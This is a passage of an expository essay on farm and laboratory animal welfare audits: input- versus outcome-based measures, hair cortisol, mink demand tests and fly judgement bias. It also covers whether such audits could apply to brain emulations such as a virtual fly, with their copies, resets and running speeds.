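| Ruggedness | Small changes in conditions do not alter the result. | A farm gets a similar result on another day if nothing important has changed. |

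Selectivity and trueness make up most of what "validity" usually covers. Researchers can test them by comparing a measure with an already validated one, or by comparing animals they have treated differently, as in the calf example. If neither is possible, they have to rely on experts agreeing that the measure makes sense, which is the weakest support.

Sunken eyes are an example of why the Danish dehydration checks proved so little. A calf with sunken eyes needs fluids urgently, often into a vein, so the sign appears far too late to reveal a daily wait at a crowded drinker. It is useful after a very long journey in hot weather, when an inspector needs to find severe dehydration.

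Knierim and colleagues give numerical thresholds for precision. When observers count things, such as how often cows fight, the correlation between their counts should be above 0.70 and preferably above 0.8. For categories, such as lesion scores, researchers often use kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. It should be above 0.40 and preferably above 0.6. The lower limits are for measures that are very important and hard to score more consistently. A scale with ten grades of lameness could pick up smaller differences than one with three, but it would give observers more chances to disagree.

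Not all of Welfare Quality meets these standards. Andreasen and colleagues report that observers agreed well on qualitative behaviour assessment, the rating of a herd's mood, in some studies but not in others. Researchers who repeated assessments with the pig protocol had difficulty with rare problems. Michelsen, Hakansson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying areas of animal welfare concern in different production stages*, say that these studies led to calls for measures of common problems. If one sow in a hundred has a prolapse, about three quarters of random samples of 30 sows will contain no case at all, and a farm's result will change from visit to visit by chance. But dropping prolapses from an audit because they are rare would make the audit worse, even though the results would be steadier, because a prolapse is very painful.

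Inputs are often easier to measure precisely, but they can fail the other tests. The number of pigs per drinker is easy to count, but Michelsen and colleagues admit that there is little research for or against their experts' view that more than ten or fifteen pigs per drinker seriously harms welfare. An inspector may also record that equipment exists without finding out whether it works, as happened in their study with the sprinklers that cool pigs in hot weather.

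### Nine protocols and a stress hormone

Knierim and colleagues' test of trueness is difficult to apply to overall welfare because there is no agreed standard to compare a score with. Van Eerdenburg, Hof and colleagues (2021), in *The Relation between Hair-Cortisol Concentration and Various Welfare Assessments*, tried using cortisol as the standard. Cattle release this hormone under stress, and it builds up in their hair as it grows, so a few centimetres of hair should reflect about three months. They collected hair from about ten cows on each of 58 Dutch farms, which were recruited in much the same way as the 60 farms above and may include some of them. They compared the cortisol levels with the results of nine welfare protocols and with the local vets' general impression of each farm.

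Most protocols' scores had no clear relationship with the cows' cortisol, which should have been lower on farms with better scores. Welfare Quality's overall result had a correlation of 0.09 with cortisol. The Welfare Monitor's was 0.46, so cows on the farms it rated highly tended to have *more* cortisol. The vets' impression came closest to the expected pattern, at −0.28, but this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

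Access to pasture was also correlated with higher cortisol in the cows' hair (0.65 when inspectors scored access by Welfare Quality's method). The researchers took the hair samples at the end of the indoor season, and they suggest that farms without pasture may have had the best barns because their cows never leave them. The correlation therefore doesn't show that grazing stresses cows. Any input can be confounded in this way, because farmers who provide less of one thing may provide more of another.

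Hair cortisol is also a doubtful measure. Samples stored for a year gave lower readings than fresh ones, late pregnancy raises the hormone, and some studies find that long-term stress dampens the body's response instead of raising it. The poor correlations could therefore reflect flaws in the protocols, in hair cortisol as a measure, or in both.

According to the paper's abstract, the protocols measure something similar, but according to its conclusion, they correlate badly with each other. Both statements are partly true, because the assessments fall into two groups. In the first group, Welfare Quality, a modified version of it and the Welfare Monitor agree with one another. The second group consists of four other Dutch protocols, an index that Tuyttens and colleagues developed and the vets' impressions, which also agree with one another, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.69. There are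 no significant positive correlations between the two groups.

According to the review *Animal-based welfare indicators for dairy cows and their validity and practicality*, Tuyttens' index combines six outcome measures: lameness, leanness, deaths, hairless patches, wounds and swellings, and the cell count in the milk. The index uses data from the Welfare Quality visit, yet its correlation with Welfare Quality's overall result was only 0.21. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how the protocols select and combine observations. The index correlated more strongly, at 0.56, with the Cow Comfort Scoring System, which relies mainly on features of the barn.

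That is probably the best evidence from these farms that inputs can predict outcomes in general, but the relationship is only moderate. A rank correlation of 0.56 leaves about two thirds of the variation in the farms' ranking unexplained, so an inspector could use the barn score to decide which farms to visit first but not to judge how the cows on a particular farm were doing.

### Poor housing and healthy-looking pigs

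A Danish study of pigs seems to go further and suggest that inputs hardly matter. Two universities and the national veterinary authority developed the Danish Animal Welfare Index to follow welfare across the country. Michelsen and colleagues used its pig protocols on 21 farms, covering pregnant sows, nursing sows, piglets and growing pigs. They asked 26 experts to rate each possible finding from 0 to 100, with 50 as the threshold for acceptable welfare. A farm's score for a measure was the average rating across its animals. On one farm, 37% of the pregnant sows were clean, 43% had some manure on them (rated 45) and 20% had a lot (rated 30):

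$$0.37 \times 100 + 0.43 \times 45 + 0.20 \times 30 \approx 62$$

Across the four groups of pigs, 24 measures had a median score below 50. All but one, sores on piglets' front knees, concerned resources or management, such as floors, space, crates and tail docking. From the farms with the lowest total scores to those with the highest, the average for resource-based measures rose from about 60 to about 70. The average for animal-based measures stayed at around 90, so better resources did not go with visibly healthier pigs on these farms.

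Averaging is part of the explanation. Suppose one sow in ten has an injury rated 20 and the rest are uninjured and score 100. The farm scores $0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 20 = 92$. If every sow lies on a floor rated 40, the farm scores 40. Injuries usually affect a minority of animals and floors affect all of them, so averaging pushes outcome scores towards the top of the scale, where farms can't differ much. An audit that averaged over thousands of copies of an emulation would probably have the same problem. Severe distress in a few copies would barely change the average, while a mediocre setting shared by all of them would lower it much more.

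The choice of measures and sample also made the pigs look better off. The protocol ignored moderate lameness in pregnant sows, counting them as lame only if they could barely put weight on a leg or could not walk. The sample left out pigs in hospital pens. Very few of the outcome measures concerned behaviour, where the effects of confinement would be most likely to appear. A sow about to give birth is strongly motivated to build a nest but can't do it properly in a crate, and she may be frustrated for days without a mark on her body. All the farms kept their nursing sows in crates, so the study had no uncrated nursing sows for comparison.

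The two averages were not entirely separate either. For the overall scores, the researchers grouped castration, tail docking, ear notching and age at weaning with the animal-based measures, although these are things the farmer does. They also replaced missing data with the average of the other farms, which makes farms look more alike.

The flat line shows that an inspector could not have worked out the pigs' clinical condition from the resource score, or the resource score from their clinical condition. It doesn't show that space and flooring are unimportant to pigs, or that the pigs on these farms were doing well. Michelsen and colleagues conclude that the farms have the most room to improve in their resources. That is reasonable if the experts were right about what pigs need, but the scores can't confirm that they were, because the scores depend on the experts' opinions. The knee sores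 are better evidence, because piglets get them from rubbing against hard floors, other studies have found more of them on concrete, and most of these farms had concrete where the piglets rested.

The sample was small and not very representative. The team contacted 447 farms, and only 17% of those selected agreed to take part. Further recruitment brought the total to 81, but a misunderstanding led the two universities to use slightly different protocols. Michelsen and colleagues therefore kept only the 21 farms that one university had visited. They did not test whether the five observers there agreed with each other.

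### How current protocols use both

Welfare Quality's scientists intended outcome measures to detect harm and input measures to locate its causes, and the studies above fit that division. If cows keep hitting the stall dividers, the farmer needs to know how wide the stalls are, and can widen them. *A weak point analysis of welfare in Danish dairy herds* (Otten, Rousing and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about protocols for advising farmers. Inputs can also reveal a risk before any animal is hurt.

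Recent protocols therefore use both kinds of measure. The dairy version of the Danish index has 13 resource-based and 16 animal-based measures. In 2015, Otten and colleagues applied it and Welfare Quality to 60 herds with 3,591 cows. Under both protocols, water supply was the main concern, and there were also problems with resting comfort and udder health. Both scored farms poorly on opportunity for natural behaviour, but Welfare Quality marked them down for not letting cows graze, and the Danish index for having too few cow brushes. Each protocol judged behaviour partly by an input, so the advice a farmer received would have depended on which input its designers had chosen.

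Shorter protocols that rely only on outcomes have different gaps. Tuyttens' six-measure index takes a third to half as long as the full protocol and agrees well with expert opinion. But all six measures concern injury, disease, thinness or death, so a herd could score well while its cows were thirsty or afraid of people. The review reports that the index's developers recommended publishing a disclaimer about what it might miss.

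The mixed approach has spread furthest in the Netherlands. The International Dairy Federation, an industry body, reports that 96% of Dutch dairy farmers were using the Welfare Monitor by 2020 and that it is now part of the Cow Compass, a broader risk analysis for farms. The Cow Compass was one of the nine protocols in the cortisol study, and its welfare score correlated slightly negatively with the Monitor's (−0.27). Farmers who use both could therefore see the same herd score better than most on one and worse than most on the other.

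## What an inspector could check in an emulation's environment

Resource-based measures predicted outcomes poorly on farms, partly because an inspector who visits a barn once can measure the stalls and test the drinkers but can't tell how hot the barn was in July or whether a trough ran dry last week. The operator of an emulation could look up the equivalent facts in the software. Resource-based measures might therefore work better for emulations than they have for cows.

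### The case for resource-based audits

This case is an inference from how such software works, and it has four premises:

1. The software holds a value for every feature of the virtual environment, so an inspector could look up any of them.
2. The inspector could do this continuously and exactly.
3. The operator could build the standard into the program, so that the emulation runs only while its surroundings meet it.
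4. An emulation whose surroundings meet a good standard will usually fare well.

Another advantage of resource-based audits is that they can be done without first settling whether the emulation feels anything. Bostrom (2018) argues in *The Interests of Digital Minds* that people who are unsure whether a digital mind has experiences should still take precautions, especially easy and inexpensive ones. Adding a shelter to a virtual cage would be one. The startup Eon Systems has already made a similar promise about its virtual fly. Its chief executive, Andregg (2026), wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, but that the company was working to give it "a rich environment, not just a test box".

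The first premise is mostly right. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) reviews models that join a simulated nervous system to a simulated body. In principle, researchers can read and change any variable in such a model, whereas in living animals they struggle to measure internal forces without invasive methods and often have to infer sensory signals.

An operator may be able to read everything in an emulation without being able to store it all. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulated mouse brain would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. Saving its full state every 15 milliseconds would produce roughly 70 to 130 terabytes per second. A log of the environment alone would be far smaller, but someone would have to decide in advance what to log. The operator could instead save a starting state and the later inputs, then rerun any hour that an inspector asked about. If the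 emulation can suffer, however, rerunning an hour in which it suffered would make it suffer again.

A program that checked an emulation's surroundings every 15 milliseconds would make 5.76 million checks a day, far more than a farm inspector could make. The checks would be exact, but only about the model. Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that body models often use rigid parts and lack detailed sense organs, and that modellers often have to guess properties such as how strongly a joint's motor responds to a command. An inspector could measure the depth of virtual straw to six decimal places without learning whether it gives way under a body as real straw does.

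The third premise holds for anything someone can express as a number. A program could easily enforce a minimum floor area, but it could not enforce "a rich environment" until somebody had defined richness. One dirty bowl can make Welfare Quality's thirst score fall sharply, and a rule that badly drawn, once in the code, would apply to every emulation running on it. The program would also need a response when conditions fell below the standard. If it stopped the emulation, which is the obvious response, the standard would have to cover stopping too.

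The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which has the least support. The premise could be false because the surroundings don't reach the emulated mind as specified, or because the standard is wrong for that kind of mind.

### What reaches the virtual fly

Eon's fly, which the company presented in March 2026, shows how much can get lost between the environment and the brain. It is too simplified to count as an emulation in the sense used here, but it has the components that one would need. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company assembled it mainly from other researchers' published work:

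- **The brain model** has about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, taken from the wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold.
- **The vision model** predicts the activity of 64 types of cell that process visual motion.
- **The body** has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly.
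- **The physics engine** works out forces and contacts as the body moves.

These parts run in a loop. An event in the virtual world activates chosen sensory neurons, and the brain model calculates the response. The software reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands from the brain to the body and turns it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again. Eon concedes that updating every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

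The software transmits only a few kinds of event from the virtual world to the brain. When a leg or the mouthparts touch sugar, it activates neurons for sweet taste. "Virtual dust" activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, and the fly grooms itself. Nobody knows exactly how strongly a given stimulus should drive these neurons, so Eon's team chose the mappings by hand. Another company could build an identical arena but have the sugar stimulate the taste neurons ten times as strongly, and an inspector who checked only the arena would find no difference.

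The fly's vision is a clearer example. The software works out how the fly's visual neurons would respond and passes this to the brain model, but this input affects behaviour so little that Eon calls it somewhat "decorative". An inspector could correctly record good lighting and varied scenery, though neither would have much effect on what the fly does. A later demonstration, in which a model of a fly's nervous system appeared to play the video game Beat Saber, had a similar weakness. Mineault reports that its maker had overtrained the model on a single track and that the model barely used the visual input.

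Visual input might still matter inside the brain model. When Eon's team activated the neurons that detect an approaching object, the neurons that normally trigger escape also became active. But the team had not yet given the body any escape behaviour. A growing dark shape could therefore activate the escape neurons in a fly that could not flee, and a shelter would not help it.

"Food provided" could mean at least five things for this fly:

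| Possible meaning | What happens in Eon's system |
|---|---|
| There is food in the scene | The banana slices are a visual stand-in for invisible taste cues |
| The fly can get to it | The fly follows the cues and walks to the source |
| The food reaches its senses | Contact with sugar activates sweet-taste neurons |
| The fly eats | Activity in a motor neuron sets off the feeding movement |
| The meal meets a need | The model largely lacks internal states such as hunger and satiety |

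An inspector could check off the first four. The fifth is the main reason farms have feed standards, but the emulated fly has little or no hunger for a meal to relieve. Eon says the model also largely lacks hormonal changes and learning.

A resource-based audit might not reveal whether an emulation has a brain model at all. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of Eon's claims, points out that the body's controllers had already been trained to walk and groom before anyone connected the brain model. These controllers stand in for about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. According to the critique, a script that made the body groom when dusty, feed on contact with sugar and otherwise walk would produce a very similar video. The audit would give that script the same marks as the brain model, because the arena would be the same. Watching the behaviour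 might not reveal the difference either, as the fly body driven by a worm's wiring diagram showed.

Leaving out the nerve cord may also deprive the fly of much of what its body would normally sense. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's brain and nerve cord that appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. Most neurons that control a muscle or organ get their strongest connections from sensory neurons in the same part of the body, and the brain influences them less. The finding is anatomical, and the researchers still have to test what the circuits do. If the pattern holds, a model of the brain alone lacks many of the circuits through which a fly's surroundings affect it.

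An inspector could address part of this problem by checking the interface as well as the environment. A record of the signals that reach each sensory neuron would still be a resource-based measure, since it describes what the operator delivers, and it would reveal vision that hardly matters or sugar that has no taste. The inspector would need to know what the signals should be. Wang-Chen and Ramdya describe a method that might help, in which researchers replay a real animal's recorded movements in a simulated body and work out what its senses would have detected.

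The inspector would also need the code. When The Decoder covered the fly, Eon had released its brain model, which other scientists had already published, but not the software that connects the model to the body. Outsiders therefore could not examine the code that determined what the fly received.

### Would an emulated mouse need what a mouse needs?

Even with a perfect interface, an inspector could be applying the wrong standard. Farm standards come from experience with living animals, and even they can be wrong, as Welfare Quality's standard for trough space may have been for the Danish herds. Bostrom says that animal welfare rules can inspire rules for digital minds, but that nobody can assume that what suits an animal will suit a digital mind.

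A mouse makes a good test case because laboratories have detailed rules for keeping mice, and Eon has said it plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. No such emulation exists, so what follows is inference.

**Feed.** A living mouse needs food for energy and to build tissue. An emulated mouse would run on electricity and could not starve, but it might still feel hungry. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) explains that internal organs constantly send signals to the nervous system, and that feedback loops keep blood sugar and water within narrow limits. An emulated brain would still contain the circuits that respond to those signals. Zanichelli and colleagues note that an embodied emulation would have to receive information about hormones as well as light and sound.

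An emulated mouse's need for feed would depend on how the operator modelled its body. If its virtual blood sugar fell between meals, it would need regular meals much as a living mouse does. If the operator fixed every signal at the level of a well-fed animal, the mouse might never be hungry, though it might still want to forage and gnaw. Living mice that cannot make leptin, a hormone released by fat, overeat and become obese. In the worst case, an operator who left leptin out of the model might accidentally create a mouse that was always hungry, and an inspector who checked only whether it had feed would not detect the problem.

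**Temperature.** An emulated mouse could not freeze to death, but it might feel cold if its virtual skin sent the signals that cold skin sends. An inspector should therefore check these signals rather than the air temperature in the virtual cage. An operator could hold them at a comfortable level whatever the virtual thermometer showed. The mouse might still need nesting material, because, like a crated sow, it might be motivated to build a nest even if it was never cold.

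**Space.** In a real cage, floor area limits the build-up of waste and disease and lets mice run, explore and get away from each other. An emulated mouse would face waste and disease only if somebody programmed them, but the needs to run, explore and get away are more likely to survive copying because they depend on the brain. Floor area would be a poor measure of how well a virtual cage met those needs. The operator could double it without adding anything to explore, or join opposite edges of the cage so that a mouse could keep running in one direction but would pass the same burrow each time round. Halving the size of the virtual body would also make the cage roomier without changing its dimensions.

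A need seems to carry over when the emulated brain still registers that something is missing. It disappears if it depended on living tissue, or if the operator has set the relevant signal to a constant. Switching off hunger to meet a feed standard differs from filling the feeder because it changes the emulated mouse rather than its conditions.

High fidelity could solve the calibration problem for resource-based audits. If an emulation reproduces the causes of a mouse's behaviour, and its interface delivers what a mouse's body would deliver, then whatever is bad for a mouse should be bad for the emulation. This argument is good when the emulation is that complete, but it doesn't help much with present models, because modellers still mostly leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes with states such as hunger and arousal and alters how whole circuits respond. For emulations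 in between, auditors would have to test inputs against outcomes, as with stall widths, so they would need a trustworthy outcome measure before they could set the input standard.

### Running speed, copies and resets

Inspectors also cannot use fidelity to judge conditions that no animal has ever lived in. An operator could change how fast the emulation runs, stop it, copy it, return it to an earlier state or alter its software. A standard would have to cover all of these, and there is no evidence yet on where to set the limits.

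An inspector could check how fast the emulation runs. If the brain, body and environment all ran ten times faster, the emulation should notice no difference, because their timing relative to each other would stay the same. But its contact with people would change. An eight-hour night without supervision would last more than three days for the emulation. Anyone writing a rule that requires daily checks would therefore have to specify whether a day is measured in the emulation's time or in outside time.

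The brain and body could also run at different speeds. If the brain ran ten times faster but the body still updated every 15 milliseconds, the brain would wait 150 milliseconds of its own time for each update, and its limbs would seem sluggish. Andregg expects future uploads to be able to run faster than real time, but running too slowly is the more immediate problem. The fastest single chips could do the calculations for a simple mouse model, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but each has at most 288 gigabytes of memory. The model would need the memory of four to seven chips, and exchanging data between them could slow it down.

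An inspector could check that the emulated brain and its environment always pause and resume together. A complete pause should be unlike any deprivation on a farm, because nothing happens in the emulation until it resumes. Partial pauses are more worrying. If only the environment stopped, the emulation might be left without any sensation. If only the brain stopped, the emulation could resume to find its companions gone or a threat beside it. An inspector could not use logs to settle the ethical question of whether leaving an emulation paused forever would wrong it.

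**Copying.** A farmer can't produce a thousand cows after breakfast and have none by evening, but an operator could do the equivalent with copies. An audit would need a register of every copy that had run, including deleted ones, and would have to check provision for each copy separately. The total exposure to a set of conditions would be

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,t_i$$

where $n$ is the number of copies, $r_i$ is how many times faster than normal copy $i$ runs, and $t_i$ is how long it runs by the clock. Fifty copies running at ten times normal speed for eight hours would add up to 4,000 hours, or more than five months, in a single working day. A mild discomfort that a laboratory would tolerate for one mouse for an afternoon looks different on that scale.

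An operator could frighten an emulated mouse in a test, restore its saved state and repeat the test a hundred times. Each run would look like a first exposure, so a rule allowing one frightening test per animal might permit all hundred. The mouse wouldn't build up bad memories, but it also couldn't learn that the test was harmless. Andregg says the present fly cannot form long-term memories. That complicates the promise of a rich environment, because a new arena every day might offer nothing extra to a fly that can't remember the old one.

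An operator could change every emulation overnight with a software update, much faster than a farmer could rebuild a stall. If an update doubled the strength of the signals that the interface passes on from damaged skin, the same virtual scratch might hurt much more, even though the environment hadn't changed. An audit would need a record of every version of the brain model, body, interface and physics engine, and a new check of the interface after each change.

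### A welfare code for artificial minds

The preprint *Lions and Tigers and AI, Oh My* (2024) adapts the Five Freedoms, a farm animal welfare code, into a proposed "Five Freedoms of AI Welfare". It concerns conscious AI systems in general, so applying it to emulations is a further step.

| Farm animals: freedom from | AI: freedom from |
|---|---|
| thirst, hunger and malnutrition | lack of resources, such as electricity, computing power, data and network access |
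| discomfort | discomfort and harm, through a robot body, the servers or a virtual world |
| pain, injury and disease | malfunction and gradual degradation |
| fear and distress | fear and distress |
| limits on normal behaviour | constraints on inherent functions |

The proposal has some advantages. It allows for the possibility that stresses in a virtual world seem real to the mind living there, and it doesn't depend on granting AI systems legal personhood. It also attributes fear to a perceived lack of control, which could be useful for emulations too, because an inspector could count how often an environment changed without warning or how often an emulation resumed somewhere unfamiliar.

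Its main weakness is the step from the condition to the feeling. The preprint writes this as

$$V^- = f(Q, x)$$

where $V^-$ is negative feeling, $Q$ is the quality of the experience and $x$ is one of the five bad conditions. But it never specifies $f$, so the formula gives no way to tell how much computing power is too little or how much malfunction is too much, and the code has no thresholds. The preprint accepts that stress hormones would not be available as a measure and that nobody knows what behaviour a conscious AI would show in discomfort.

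The preprint's translation of hunger into a lack of resources also fits emulations badly. An emulated mouse that ran short of computing power would notice nothing if its whole world slowed down with it. But if its virtual stomach kept signalling that it was empty, the mouse might be miserable even with all the electricity and computing power it could use. An auditor who followed the preprint's wording would report a problem only in the first case. The code also doesn't cover running speed, pausing, copying or memory resets.

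Another difficulty is that the preprint derives an AI's inherent functions largely from the purpose it was designed for. It imagines a conscious traffic system called CURT, which needs power, maintenance, working cameras and someone to call when traffic overwhelms it. Only the last of these, the preprint says, goes beyond what an organisation would have to do for a system that wasn't conscious. That is convenient when a system's interests match its owner's, but an emulated mouse would inherit its motives from a living mouse, and they might not suit the work an operator had copied it to do.

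The preprint does not establish how particular practices affect particular AI systems, but suggests studying this in later research. It compares such research to studies of the stress that intensive housing causes in hens, which required scientists to examine the hens themselves.

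## What behaviour, choices and reports can show

An inspector who examined an emulation itself could watch what it does, offer it choices or, if it is a copy of a human, ask it how it feels. Ziesche and Yampolskiy have proposed an "AI welfare science" that would borrow such methods from research on animals. Animals and many digital minds can't tell people how they are, so researchers would look for indirect signs. They would have to test these signs separately for each kind of mind, as they do for each species.

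Ziesche and Yampolskiy divide the signs of suffering into functional ones, which in an animal means its physiology, and behavioural ones. They admit that nobody knows of a functional parameter that indicates suffering in an AI. Programmers can measure how much time and storage an algorithm uses, but no one has linked these figures to a feeling. Ziesche and Yampolskiy recommend collecting the data anyway, because doing so takes little effort and later researchers may find a sign of suffering in it. But those researchers would first need to know when the mind had been suffering, probably from its behaviour, choices or reports.

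### Lifelike behaviour and the digital sphinx

Watching an animal is inexpensive and disturbs it little. *Review of Rat (Rattus norvegicus), Mouse (Mus musculus), Guinea pig (Cavia porcellus)* (Cohen and Ho, 2023) lists 190 animal-based welfare indicators for rabbits, guinea pigs, rats and mice, 99 of which concern behaviour. Many come from textbooks and pet websites, many still lack validation, and none measures an affective state directly.

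An animal's behaviour is good evidence of how it functions because its own nervous system produces the behaviour. A cow with a sore foot limps because signals from the foot change how her brain and spinal cord move the leg. An inspector of an emulation would have to establish that the software produces behaviour in a similar way. The digital sphinx, a simulated fly, walks with a worm's wiring diagram for a brain, so a simulated animal can behave recognisably without its own species' nervous system producing the behaviour.

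Tuthill and colleagues built it as a loop with four steps:

1. The fly's body has 148 sensors that register the angles and movements of its legs and trunk.
2. The software mixes these signals at random and passes them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. It ignores what each neuron detects in a real worm, so a neuron for smell might receive the angle of a knee.
3. Activity spreads through the worm's 302 neurons. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection, and the chemical that a neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the next one.
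4. A separate artificial neural network, the decoder, reads the activity of the worm's motor neurons and turns it into commands for the 42 actuators that move the fly's legs.

The team trained only the decoder and left the worm's connections unchanged. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries many outputs and adjusts towards those that earn a higher reward. Here the reward came from matching the recorded leg movements of real flies. After training, the fly walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination, although worms have no legs and a fly's legs alone need more motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total.

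Tuthill and colleagues conclude that the decoder was responsible for the result. They think the worm's network only supplied activity varied enough for the decoder to use, and that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well.

The journal *eLife* published the work in August 2026 as a preprint with three reviews. The editors considered the evidence for the basic claim solid, but one reviewer pointed out that the team had never tried a random network, and asked them to do so or to shuffle the worm's connections. Two reviewers noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder may have picked up a real rhythm from the worm's circuits and adapted it to walking. One of them also suspected that the method would work less well for behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight.

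These reservations don't affect the main lesson for welfare audits, which is that lifelike behaviour doesn't prove fidelity. A single realistic walk driven by the wrong animal's brain is enough to show this, even if the worm contributed a rhythm. The reservations do limit how far the result extends. Imitating a short recording of walking may be easy, as one reviewer remarked. Imitating an animal that changes its choices sensibly over several weeks would probably be harder for a decoder.

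The sphinx casts most doubt on measures such as gait scoring. A decoder trained to copy healthy flies learns to produce a healthy gait, so injuring the virtual leg might change the activity of the emulated neurons without causing a limp. A decoder trained on lame cows could produce a limp even if the brain model received no injury signal. An inspector therefore needs separate evidence that the brain model controls the behaviour, and that the interface connects the model to the right senses and muscles.

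One reviewer asked how the team could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they had not known it from the start. An auditor would face the same problem. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, suggests checking whether a randomly connected network can produce the same behaviour, which partly answers the question. An auditor could have the operator swap the brain model for a random network and retrain the decoder. If the gait score stayed the same, the auditor could learn nothing from it about the original brain model. If the score got worse, the brain model would be contributing to the gait in some way, though not necessarily in the way a real brain does.

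Changes in behaviour can still be a useful warning. If an emulated mouse stopped grooming or exploring after a software update, the operator would have to look for a fault in the model or a problem in the mouse's conditions. Unchanged behaviour would be much weaker evidence that all was well.

### What an animal will pay for

Researchers can give an animal a choice instead of interpreting what it does on its own. In the simplest preference test, they offer two options and record which one it takes. The result shows only which option the animal prefers at that moment. *An effective environmental enrichment framework*, a guide to improving the surroundings of farm animals, gives the example of cattle that prefer pasture in the evening but a feedlot in the morning, because they lie down on the pasture and feed in the feedlot. An animal may also choose the better of two options without caring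 much about either.

To test how much an animal wants something, researchers make it work for access, for example by pressing a lever many times, squeezing through a narrow gap or pushing a heavy door. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, a 2023 paper on measuring farm animal welfare, recommends comparing the most effort the animal will make with the effort it will make for food, which certainly matters to it.

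Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, used this method to find out what mink on fur farms lack. As they describe in a draft of the paper, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, they housed eight males and eight females one to a cage. Each cage had doors to seven compartments. Six held a pool 20 centimetres deep, a raised platform, a nest box of hay, toys, a plastic tunnel, and unfamiliar objects such as traffic cones, respectively. The seventh was empty, to show how much effort the mink would make for extra space alone. The researchers increased the weight on the doors from zero to 1.25 kilograms, keeping each of the six weights in place for a week.

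One of their measures was the price elasticity of demand, which describes how sharply visits fall as the price rises:

$$E = \frac{\Delta \log(\text{visits})}{\Delta \log(\text{price})}$$

Suppose a mink visits both the pool and the toys 20 times a day. When the door weight doubles, the mink still visits the pool 18 times a day but the toys only five times. The elasticity is about −0.15 for the pool and −2 for the toys. *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, which describes a similar test for mice, explains that a value near zero suggests a necessity and a strongly negative one suggests a luxury.

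The pool ranked first on all four measures that Mason and colleagues used, including elasticity of demand and the heaviest weight the mink would push to gain access. According to Science News' *Consumer survey*, the mink pushed 17% more weight in total to reach the pool than to reach the hay, their second choice. They came from stock that had lived in captivity for more than seventy generations, and *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 scientific opinion, reports that they had no experience of open water before the experiment.

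The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50% without food and by 34% without the pool, but did not rise without the hay or the empty compartment. The draft says the responses to losing food and losing the pool were statistically indistinguishable, but it reports a test value ($t = 2.47$) that would normally indicate a significant difference with 14 animals, so either the number or the claim is wrong. The rise without the pool is still informative, because it connects the mink's willingness to work to reach the pool with a stress response when they couldn't reach it. Mason and colleagues conclude that caged mink are probably frustrated, especially by being unable to swim, though other studies of whether mink need swimming water have had mixed results.

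The number of times an animal presses a lever for a resource can also be a misleading measure of how much it wants that resource. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* warns that an animal in a bare cage may enjoy pressing the lever for its own sake, in which case the researchers are partly measuring boredom. It adds that there are few robust data on the strength of animals' preferences.

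An auditor testing an emulation would have to check that the effort of reaching a resource registers in the emulated brain. A virtual door can weigh 1.25 kilograms, but the weight makes no difference to the emulation if the interface never signals effort or fatigue. Food can serve as a standard of comparison only if the emulation gets hungry, so it won't work if an operator holds the emulation's virtual blood sugar constant. The emulation must also remember what is behind each door. An auditor could use waiting time instead of effort, but the emulation would then need some sense of delay.

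If these conditions hold, preference tests could show which of a living mouse's needs an emulated mouse keeps. Nobody knows this now, which is a practical problem for resource-based audits. An operator could make the emulated mouse work harder and harder for nesting material and see whether it kept working. If it did, that would be a good reason to include nesting material in the standard, even while people still disagreed about whether the mouse felt anything.

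But a preference isn't proof of feeling. A few lines of code could rank the pool above the hay and produce a tidy demand curve. Ziesche and Yampolskiy acknowledge this problem and propose giving AI systems choices that are either unrelated to their goals or serve them equally well, so that a preference would not simply reflect the task. Until there is evidence to the contrary, they would treat an AI's repeated actions as the pursuit of a goal, not as attempts to escape suffering. An emulated mink's choices would be stronger evidence of feeling than the code's if they came from the same neural processes as a living mink's, but an auditor would need evidence about those processes to establish that.

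### Reading mood from ambiguous cues

People who are anxious or depressed tend to interpret ambiguous events as bad news. Researchers use judgement-bias tests to look for the same tendency in animals. *Cognitive bias in animal behavior science*, a philosophical paper, describes the usual design. Researchers teach an animal that one cue, such as a low tone, means a reward, and that another, such as a high tone, means a smaller reward or a punishment. Once the animal responds differently to each, they present a cue in between. An animal that responds as it does to the first cue counts as "optimistic", and one that responds as it does to the second counts as "pessimistic".

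Deakin, Mendl and colleagues (2018), in *State-dependent judgement bias in Drosophila*, tested whether a bad state biases fruit flies' judgement. They paired one smell with electric shocks for a minute, then another with sugar for a minute. They shook half of the 30 vials of flies for a minute to put those flies in a bad state and left the rest alone. Then they gave the flies two minutes to choose between plain air and either the sugar smell, the shock smell or an equal mixture of the two. They tested each vial with only one of these smells, so there were five shaken and five undisturbed vials for each.

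| Smell offered | Share of shaken flies approaching it, compared with undisturbed flies | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 16 percentage points lower | 0.06 |
| Mixture | 19 points lower | 0.025 |
| Shock | 10 points higher | 0.23 |

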